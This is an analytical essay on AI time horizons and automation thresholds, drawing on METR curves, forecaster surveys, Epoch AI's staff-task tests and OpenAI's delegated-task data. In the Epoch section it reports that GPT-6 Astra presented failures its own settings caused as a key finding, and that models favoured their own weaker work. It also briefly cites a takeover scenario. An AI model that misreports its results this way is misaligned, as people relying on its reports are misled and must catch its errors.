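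Most evidence since then has come as scores rather than horizons. In spring 2025, the best AI scored a little over 40 percent on OSWorld, whose tasks had a median length of 112 seconds. People scored about 73 percent. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier version. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report another rapid gain in computer use. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty.

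Progress on whole paid projects looks slower. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance jobs, and the best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard in late 2025. By mid-2026 the figure was still below 5 percent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). That is a little behind the software trend. On METR's curve, tripling the horizon takes about six months at the current pace and would raise a success rate of 2.5 percent only to about 6 percent. The result also predates the newest models, so it isn't strong evidence of stagnation.

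The horizon an employer measures for a model would also depend on the quality of work the employer needs. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI's work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning useful without edits. In late 2025, AI reached 7 on about 65 percent of tasks, but its chance of reaching 9, or "superior" quality, never exceeded 50 percent however much time it had.

### What one threshold means across many occupations

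Suppose each occupation *i* has its own current horizon *h*, its own doubling time *D*, and its own required task length *L*. The wait until AI meets the requirement is

$$T_i = D_i \log_2\left(\frac{L_i}{h_i}\right)$$

The table applies this to three imaginary occupations. For the developer, it uses the best public AI horizon on software tasks. For the administrator, who works through a screen, it uses a horizon 50 times shorter, assuming METR's 2025 ratio still holds. The technician's job starts with the same AI horizon as the administrator's, but AI is assumed to improve at it only as fast as it did at driving.

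| Occupation | Horizon now, at 50 percent | Doubling time, months | Required horizon | Wait, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 27 hours | 3.6 | One work-month | 9 |
| Office administrator | 32 minutes | 3.6 | One work-month | 30 |
| Technician | 32 minutes | 20 | One work-month | 165 |

AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 in one occupation, 2029 in another and 2040 in a third. If all three employed the same number of people, a threshold covering two-thirds of workers would be met in 2029 and one covering all workers in 2040. Anyone who sets a horizon for the whole economy must therefore also choose how much of the economy it has to cover.

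Averaging the three horizons doesn't avoid the problem. Their mean would pass one work-month after about 15 months, almost entirely because of software, when the administrator's horizon was still about ten hours.

Jobs may also differ in the task length they require. If the administrator never has a task longer than eight hours, the wait falls from 30 months to 14, only five months longer than the developer's. Short horizons therefore delay automation less in jobs made up of short tasks. For the economy as a whole, METR expects the date to depend on progress in the last skills AI masters, much as the share of work still done by humans limits the speed of research.

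### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tried to measure automation more directly by giving AI its employees' work. In February 2026, Ho tested AI on three tasks: building an interactive website for an economic model, writing an article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. It failed all three. Ho expected AI to have a 50% chance of building the website by about late 2027, of moving the article by mid-2028, and of writing one around the end of 2028. Even within one person's job, Ho expected AI to succeed at building the website, which would take a person several days, before moving the article, which takes about two hours.

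In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the test in October. As Mantell and Stewart describe it, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and it made one attempt at each task without human help. Graders scored the work by the share of an employee's requirements it met, and 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

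*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

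Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, each averaging 65 percent. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have been meeting the easier requirements first, so the score didn't mean AI was 65 percent of the way to doing the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A person would have to catch and fix such errors, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

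The test is harsh in some ways. New employees get feedback, and Epoch AI has unusually demanding standards for research. Epoch AI also removed a chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, so the average leaves out one of AI's successes. But the 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is good evidence that these scores don't measure how much of a job AI can do.

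### When forecasters expect broad automation

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on a much broader milestone. To reach it, a commercially available AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

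The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, even odds by 2050, and a 75 percent chance by 2065. On the same assumption, superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, gave a median date of 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that the milestone doesn't arrive this century would move the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s.

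The same experts expected AI to succeed at 80 percent of eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Twenty years would allow 67 further doublings at the current pace, or 34 at the older pace of one every seven months. No plausible constant gap between software and other work is that large, so the experts must expect the trend to slow a lot or other abilities to improve much more slowly.

The survey respondents may be too cautious. Their median forecast for the best 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Underestimating progress in software makes the 2050 date less convincing, though it doesn't prove that they underestimated progress elsewhere.

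The survey also suggests that the milestone may be stricter than transformative AI requires. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to agriculture's or greater, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of reaching the automation milestone by 2039. Comparing an average with a median is inexact, but some experts apparently expect AI to transform the world before it can do nearly all office work.

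Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives an earlier date for a more demanding milestone. His median for full automation is 2040, Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He also gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. Erdil expects progress to continue in the meantime, with AI able by 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

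### Would automated research supply the missing abilities?

Supporters of an earlier threshold can accept that current AI couldn't do most jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI that does AI research could produce AI without these limits.

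If so, waiting for broad automation would leave too little time to prepare. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, is even more worried. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. An automated AI researcher would then be a useful warning even if most people still had their jobs.

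The reply depends first on research speeding up enough. In an August 2025 survey, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answers were 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI already beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. Both groups therefore thought that even this level of ability would probably not triple the pace. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled makes those odds look too low. But the reply also depends on faster AI research carrying over to other work.

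Broad labor automation requires data or some way to do without it. Programs can check code automatically, but it's much harder to judge whether an article is good or a manager's decision was right. Companies also have more reason to automate software work. By Ho's figures, the United States has 1.7 million software jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000.

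AI could get around the shortage by learning on the job, but it doesn't yet do this well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played a complex board game. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described one technical reason in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, hosted by Patel (2026). According to Zhang (张), in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates, some training methods make models lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

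Automated researchers might solve this problem, or it might not matter. Christiano argues that AI trained entirely inside a data center could still be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was more worried about a lasting gap between benchmarks and the real world. Computer-use horizons grew as fast as software horizons before AI automated much research, which is some reason to expect rapid gains in other digital work. There is much less reason to expect them in jobs where it takes months to find out whether a decision was good.

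Physical work is a harder test of the reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone leaves it out. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also leaves it out of its definition, calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI at intellectual tasks on a computer but acknowledging that most jobs involve much else. Suppose AI did all of the 35 percent of US tasks that people can do remotely, and everyone moved to the remaining 65 percent. If the economy needed all tasks in fixed proportions, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. That gain would be enormous, but far smaller than the industrial revolution's. To match the industrial revolution, AI would also have to do physical work or invent technologies that greatly reduce the need for it.

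Automated research could also speed up robotics. If it did so threefold, which is the top of Davidson's range for AI progress as a whole, the technician's wait in the example above would fall from 165 months to 55. The technician's job would still reach the threshold almost four years after the software developer's. A shorter gap would require a larger acceleration or robots that start from a longer horizon. Erdil's laundry prediction, if it comes true, would be evidence for a longer starting horizon.

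Adoption could add a further delay. Companies have often had to reorganize work before they could automate it, and AI has to be cheap enough as well as capable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than it is worth for many tasks. They expect AI's effects to become even more concentrated in a few valuable fields, such as chip design and finance. But adoption can be quick where the task is simple and the employer knows AI well. Epoch AI, for example, began to automate its chart-making once a model could do it acceptably.

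Slow adoption matters for predicting when AI will transform the economy, because the transformation may come years after AI can do most work. It offers less protection against the dangers that worry Christiano, because an AI company can use an automated researcher as soon as it has one, without waiting for hospitals or offices to reorganize.

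## Whether success should be set at 50, 80 or near 100 percent

An employer who needs 99 percent success on month-long tasks needs an AI whose 50 percent horizon is many work-years long. The exact length depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's data are informative only about the middle of that curve.

### Converting one success level into another

The simplest conversion comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50 percent horizon *h* is the AI's half-life. On a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

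$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An AI with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for the length at which success equals *p* gives

$$\text{horizon at } p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80 percent horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. As a rough check, three stretches of work that each have an 80 percent chance of success have a 0.8³, or 51 percent, chance of all succeeding. The 99 percent horizon is about 1/70 of the 50 percent horizon.

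Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. That would mean AIs seldom recover from earlier mistakes. It would also explain why METR found that 50 and 80 percent horizons double at about the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success level.

METR's logistic curve gives a stricter result. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, the exponent 1/β in METR's formula is 1.16, and the 99 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon divided by 99^1.16, or about 1/200 of it.

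A third curve is stricter still. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, after new fits to METR's data used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes during a task:

$$\text{horizon at } p = h\left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

A *k* of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a lower *k* means the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The AIs' *k* was about 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. At that value, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/1,160 as long as the 50 percent horizon.

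The table gives the 50 percent horizon an AI would need in order to reach various success levels on tasks of one work-month.

| Success on month-long tasks | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 work-month | 1 work-month | 1 work-month |
| 80 percent | 3.1 work-months | 5 work-months | 6.6 work-months |
| 90 percent | 6.6 work-months | 13 work-months | 23 work-months |
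| 99 percent | 5.8 work-years | 17 work-years | 97 work-years |

Going from 50 to 80 percent reliability takes six to ten months at the current pace, whichever curve is right. Going from 50 to 99 percent takes 22 months on the first curve, 28 on the second and 37 on the third. A forecaster who expects a one-month horizon at 50 percent in September 2027 should therefore expect one at 99 percent between mid-2029 and late 2030, if the pace holds. On Ord's original model, each further "nine" of reliability (99.9 percent, then 99.99) adds a year at the current pace, compared with two at the older pace.

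We can't tell from the measurements which column to use. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull, but the two curves are similar except at very high and very low success rates. In Ord's comparison, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's, a wider gap than the roughly sixfold one in the table. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the data, but he thought the main lesson was that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

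The curves also don't show how the failure rate changes during a single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, a constant, falling or rising failure rate could produce the same logistic curve. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks on which an AI still succeeds are mostly the easy ones. Average success therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, even if no task gets easier as the AI works through it.

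Zhao cites an analysis of repeated attempts at the same task, in which the horizon for succeeding four times in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for succeeding once. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, METR's curve would make it about seven times shorter. In Zhao's model, the smaller ratio implies a *k* of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises during a task, though Ord later concluded the opposite.

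But that inference assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models. Each time, asking a model for twice as many steps made it less accurate on the steps that both versions shared, and the largest cause seemed to be the longer lists in the prompt. An eight-hour stretch of work may therefore be harder as half of a 16-hour task than as a task of its own. This is evidence against treating a long task as a chain of independent short ones, but it doesn't affect the conversions in the table, which depend only on average success at each length.

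### Whether the gap between 50 and 80 percent is widening

The fivefold gap is an average, and measured pairs for four leading models of 2025 show how much it varies. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5.

| Model | 50 percent horizon, minutes | 80 percent horizon, minutes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 3.9 |
| o3 | 92 | 20 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 5.5 |
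| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | about 27 | 10.6 |

Across the longer series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the ratio varied between about 3.5 and 6.8 with no clear trend, although the four above suggest a widening gap. GPT-4's ratio was already 5.5.

Claude Opus 4.5 may be an exception or a statistical accident. METR's 95 percent interval for the model's 50 percent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR reads the 80 percent horizon off the same two-parameter curve, fitted to all the results. A model that does better on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower its own 80 percent horizon, according to METR's note on the method's limitations. Ord was also puzzled that the fit put the model's *k* close to that of other AIs, because the large gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons should have given it a more human-like *k*.

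By spring 2026, METR had measured an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours. In May it added a result for Claude Mythos Preview and its warning about figures above 16 hours. If one model had both a 3.1-hour horizon at 80 percent and a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent, its 50 percent horizon was at least 5.2 times as long as its 80 percent horizon. So there is no good evidence that this ratio is steadily rising, though it could be anywhere from four to ten for a particular model.

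The choice of level can still change how fast progress seems over a few months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon rose by about two minutes. In August 2025, a commenter replying to tdo took GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in AI 2027, which showed about four hours by the end of that year. The curve was far too high for 2025, but the best 80 percent horizon grew about sevenfold in the following few months.

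### Why METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon

METR publishes horizons at 50 and 80 percent but not at 99 percent, which many employers would find most useful. According to the METR note, measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An AI with a true success rate of 99 percent would fail only about three of them. In early 2026, METR's whole suite had 228 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to many hours.

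Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require almost flawless tasks. If 2 percent of tasks are broken or unfair, no AI can score above 98 percent, so every AI's 99 percent horizon is zero. On METR's curve, the same flaw would shorten a 50 percent horizon by only about 5 percent and an 80 percent horizon by about 12 percent.

Tasks that test for near-certainty have to be very short, and METR says on its results page that this makes them harder to design and to time people on. For an AI with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, the constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of 23 minutes, the logistic curve about 8 minutes, and the Weibull curve less than a minute and a half. The first two fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs. A tiny error in the measured success rate could therefore move the 99 percent horizon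 from one end of that range to the other.

METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends are so close. That is a reasonable guess about the pace, but it doesn't establish how long the 99 percent horizon is today. Even the 80 percent horizon is disputed, since the reanalysis that compared four shapes of growth found METR's figures about ten times too high.

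### Fifty percent, with checking and retries

METR chose 50 percent mainly because it is the easiest level to estimate well. Tasks near an AI's 50 percent horizon produce many successes and many failures, and the estimate at that level depends least on the shape of the curve's tails. A forecaster who wants a stricter standard can keep the 50 percent measure and require a longer task, as in the conversion table.

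A 50 percent success rate can also be useful in itself when someone can tell success from failure. Suppose an AI succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and a person checks the result in a fraction *c* of the time the task would take them, then redoes the work if the AI failed. Not counting the AI's own cost, the person spends on average *c* + (1 − *p*) of the original time, which saves labor as long as *c* is smaller than *p*. At 50 percent success, a check that takes a tenth of the time saves 40 percent of the labor, and a check that takes half the time saves nothing.

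If a program can do the checking, the AI can simply try again. Five independent attempts at 50 percent each succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$$

Retries are also cheap. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's early results that AIs were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, but only five to ten times cheaper on average. At the median ratio, five attempts would cost about a sixth as much as a person. Automatic checks are most common in software, and Greenblatt's estimates of month-long horizons on easily checked software tasks are also for 50 percent reliability.

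Real attempts aren't independent, however. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, five attempts would solve nearly all of those and none of the tasks it always failed. Its overall success would rise from 50 to about 66 percent, far short of the 97 percent that independent attempts would give.

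More attempts would hardly help, because success cannot rise above two-thirds. On METR's curve, raising success from one-half to two-thirds is equivalent to multiplying the horizon by about 2.2, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Results across METR's suite also suggest that repeated attempts help less than they would if runs were independent. Zhao cites a count in which repeated runs on a task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected under independence.

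This weakens the case for 50 percent as a threshold for replacing people. But an AI that consistently succeeds at some tasks and fails at others is easier to use than one that fails at random, because a company can learn which tasks to give it. Fifty percent success could then mean that AI fully takes over half the tasks of a given length. That is substantial partial automation, but the company still needs staff who can do the other half.

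### Eighty percent as a compromise

For the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic argue for 80 percent as the success level at which AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. Their argument starts from the claim that an AI exactly as good and as well-rounded as the human staff would score below 50 percent.

The claim follows from how METR sets task lengths and from the forecasters' added rule that an AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates a task's length, so the listed time is shorter than a typical person would need, and an equally able worker would often fail to finish within it. The distribution of people's times also matters. If it is lognormal, half of the times fall below the geometric mean. If it is less skewed, the geometric mean falls below the median, and fewer than half of equally able workers would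 beat it.

Current AIs have uneven skills. The forecasters guessed that an AI with 40 percent success at human cost and speed would reach only 45 to 50 percent if it had ten times as long. Many of its failures would be on tasks it can't do at all, while a person who misses a deadline can often finish the work later. Such an AI might need a success rate above 90 percent before it could replace the staff, because nobody would be left to do the tasks it failed.

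Lifland and Jurkovic expected that by the time AI was a superhuman coder, it would be much better at planning and correcting its mistakes, and therefore more well-rounded. They chose 80 percent because it seemed "roughly right" and because METR already reported horizons at that level. They called the choice highly uncertain but did not model that uncertainty, since a forecaster can treat any change in the reliability level as a change in the required horizon.

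GPT-5's results support the point about uneven skills, since more attempts would not have helped it with a third of the tasks near its horizon, but they don't show that 80 percent is the right correction. The argument gives a range from somewhat under 50 percent to over 90 percent, and the forecasters chose a number near the upper end because of a prediction about future AIs. If those AIs are as uneven as today's, the argument implies a success rate of at least 90 percent.

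The required success level affects their forecast less than this wide range suggests. On METR's curve, requiring 90 percent instead of 80 multiplies the necessary 50 percent horizon by about 2.6, which delays the date by five months at the current pace. Requiring only 50 percent brings the date forward by a little over eight months. Lifland's range for the required task length, from one work-month to 1,200 work-years, spans almost 14 doublings, or more than four years. The success level matters as much as task length only if it is close to 100 percent.

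Eighty percent reliability has become a common alternative to METR's main measure. According to *agent economics a botec on feasibility* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 uses it as the more conservative of the two levels. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also uses 80 percent when comparing METR-based estimates with horizons from inside OpenAI and Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter.

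### Near-certainty where errors are costly or hidden

Retries and partial automation both depend on someone noticing when the AI has failed. Suppose nobody can check the result. A person could do the task correctly at a cost of 1, the AI costs almost nothing, and a failure that goes unnoticed costs *L*. Using the AI pays only if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than 1, so the success rate has to exceed

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{L}$$

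A 50 percent success rate is enough if an unnoticed failure costs less than twice as much as the work, and 80 percent is enough if it costs less than five times as much. If a failure costs 50 times as much, the AI needs to succeed more than 98 percent of the time, and 98 percent is also the METR note's figure for some critical work. A fault in a payment system or a wrong result that a company builds on for months could easily cost that much. Ord thought much useful work needed 99 percent, and mentioned tasks that might need 99.9999 percent.

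Long projects raise the requirement further. If an AI splits a year-long project into 12 month-long pieces that nobody checks, and any bad piece ruins the project, it needs 98 percent success on each piece to have an 80 percent chance of finishing. By METR's curve, an AI with 98 percent success on tasks of one work-month would have a 50 percent horizon of almost eight work-years.

This argument is strong for AI that works without supervision. If a company keeps its engineers, their reviews and tests will catch many of the AI's mistakes, but if it replaces them all, other AIs have to check the work, and they may share the same blind spots. A 50 percent success rate is therefore least reassuring for the milestones that would matter most, in which AI takes over research altogether.

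Employers don't get 99 percent success on month-long projects from human workers. They rely on colleagues to review one another's work, on tests, and on time to fix mistakes. Requiring near-certainty from a single unaided attempt holds AI to a standard that those workers don't meet, and would probably put the threshold years after AI could replace them.

### Letting human performance set the success level

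People fall far short of a fixed reliability standard in METR's data. The logistic curve for METR's human baseliners puts their 50 percent horizon at 98 minutes and their 80 percent horizon at about eight minutes. By that curve, they would succeed at about 7 percent of tasks that take a work-month. GPT-5 had passed both human horizons by August 2025.

One proposal therefore drops the fixed success level and asks up to what length an AI succeeds more often than people do. The method fits the same kind of curve to both:

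$$p = \sigma(a - b\log_2 t)$$

Here *t* is the task's length in minutes, *a* sets how high the curve starts and *b* how steeply it falls. The human-relative horizon is the length at which the two curves cross:

$$\log_2 t = \frac{a_{\text{AI}} - a_{\text{human}}}{b_{\text{AI}} - b_{\text{human}}}$$

For people, *a* is 2.55 and *b* is 0.39, while for GPT-5 they are 4.1 and 0.58. GPT-5's success rate starts higher but falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at about 269 minutes, or four and a half hours, where both GPT-5 and the baseliners succeed about 36 percent of the time. The required success level is therefore high for short tasks and low for long ones, as people's success rate is.

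AI progress looks much faster by this measure. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The human-relative horizon can also become infinite even if AI is still imperfect. When an AI's success falls no more steeply with task length than people's does, the denominator reaches zero and the curves no longer cross. A 50 percent horizon would become infinite only if success stopped falling with length at all.

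Human success rates fall more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord noted that a constant rate would take people from 50 percent success at an hour and a half to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. But the curve also combines people of different abilities, and averaging over them would flatten it even if each person had a constant failure rate.

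The measure can be unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost as flat as the human one, with a *b* of about 0.40. Its human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million work-years, compared with a previous best of about 440 minutes. The proposal's author warned against taking the new figure literally, since both curves predict success rates close to zero on such long tasks.

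Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 444 billion minutes depends heavily on how well people did on the long tasks. METR's curve gives them a 22 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people had succeeded on 50 percent, the model's horizon would fall to 36 minutes, and it would go from being ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to slightly behind that model's 39 minutes. Stronger human results are quite plausible, since METR encouraged people to give up on long tasks and, according to its note, they often failed for reasons that had little to do with ability.

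The forecast date for matching people at every length moved much less. A curve that bends upward toward infinity reached that point in 2026 with the original human results, and around the end of that year with the stronger ones. But this stability depends on choosing that kind of curve. The data favor it only if the fit excludes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the result depends heavily on which models remain. Extending the trend in *b* alone gave a date around 2029, with wide uncertainty.

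By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found that AIs usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks. AI companies still employ engineers, so beating those people on those tasks is too low a threshold for automated coding. Comparing AIs with skilled people is still the right test for a company deciding whether to replace its staff, and it is close to Kokotajlo's view of a horizon as the task length beyond which hiring a person is the better choice. To use this comparison as a threshold, METR would have to time well-paid engineers who know the code and have good reason to finish, and it would have to use much longer tasks. The longest task in its 2025 suite took 30 hours, so the 7 percent human success rate at one work-month is an extrapolation.

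## Whether horizons on test tasks carry over to real research work

A threshold on METR's curve can mark a real change only if AI that succeeds on test tasks also succeeds on the job. METR's results page warns against concluding from the graph that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the graph often imply that conclusion. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

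Those studies show that test horizons overstate what AI can do at work, but not by how much. Better figures appeared in the autumn of 2026. METR tested models on longer and vaguer tasks, and OpenAI published success rates for the tasks its own researchers hand to agents. Ramez Naam, an author and investor, then used company data to argue that test horizons are dozens of times too long.

### METR's longer and vaguer tasks

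For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in METR's earlier suites, as well as open-ended tasks that test judgment. The 27-hour horizon comes from the longer tasks with checkable answers.

Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. A 27-hour horizon therefore depends on how accurately people can guess the length of tasks that nobody has been timed on. Cost is a likely reason for the lack of timing. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of one work-month would cost about $5 million, and 50 tasks of one work-year more than $60 million. Anyone who sets a threshold at one work-year will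 probably have to rely on estimated task lengths.

In one of the judgment tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Faisal reports the same result, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another judgment task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

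These statements can both be true if the bar was a minimum standard of quality and a design had to be considerably better before METR would use it. Neither account defines the bar, so this is only the most natural reading. It would mean that the models improved a good deal in a year but still produced no design that METR wanted to use.

METR has only a few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Staff rated how good the designs were, and those ratings don't translate into time horizons. A forecaster who thinks automated research requires good judgment therefore can't use METR's horizon curve to predict when it will arrive. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

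Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested agents on a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which agents had to discover a machine-learning technique that improved performance as much as one in a recent paper by human researchers. The human technique lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and none of the models had seen the paper. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts reached 15 percent of the human technique's gain. This was a single comparison, and it set a high standard because most human research projects don't produce anything as good as that paper. But finding such techniques would be a large part of an automated researcher's job.

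### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

The most detailed public data on real research tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use coding agents, and a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on November 18. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a human two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

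In the September report, OpenAI sorted these tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It didn't time anyone on them. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably makes the agents' success rates look too high, because it's hardest to tell whether an agent has succeeded when the request was vague. OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October, so the November rates aren't exactly comparable with the September rates.

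Two success rates are enough to fit METR's curve, which has two unknowns. Suppose the tasks in each band lie at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer. The slope for October is then

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65}}{\ln 2} \approx 0.66$$

and the 50 percent horizon is

$$h = 2.8 \times \left(\frac{0.46}{0.54}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}$$

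The table gives the results for both months.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough fit, the 50 percent horizon on delegated tasks doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tests, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and kept the 80 percent horizon low, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tests. The 80 percent figures are much less trustworthy because they come from extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the two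 bands.

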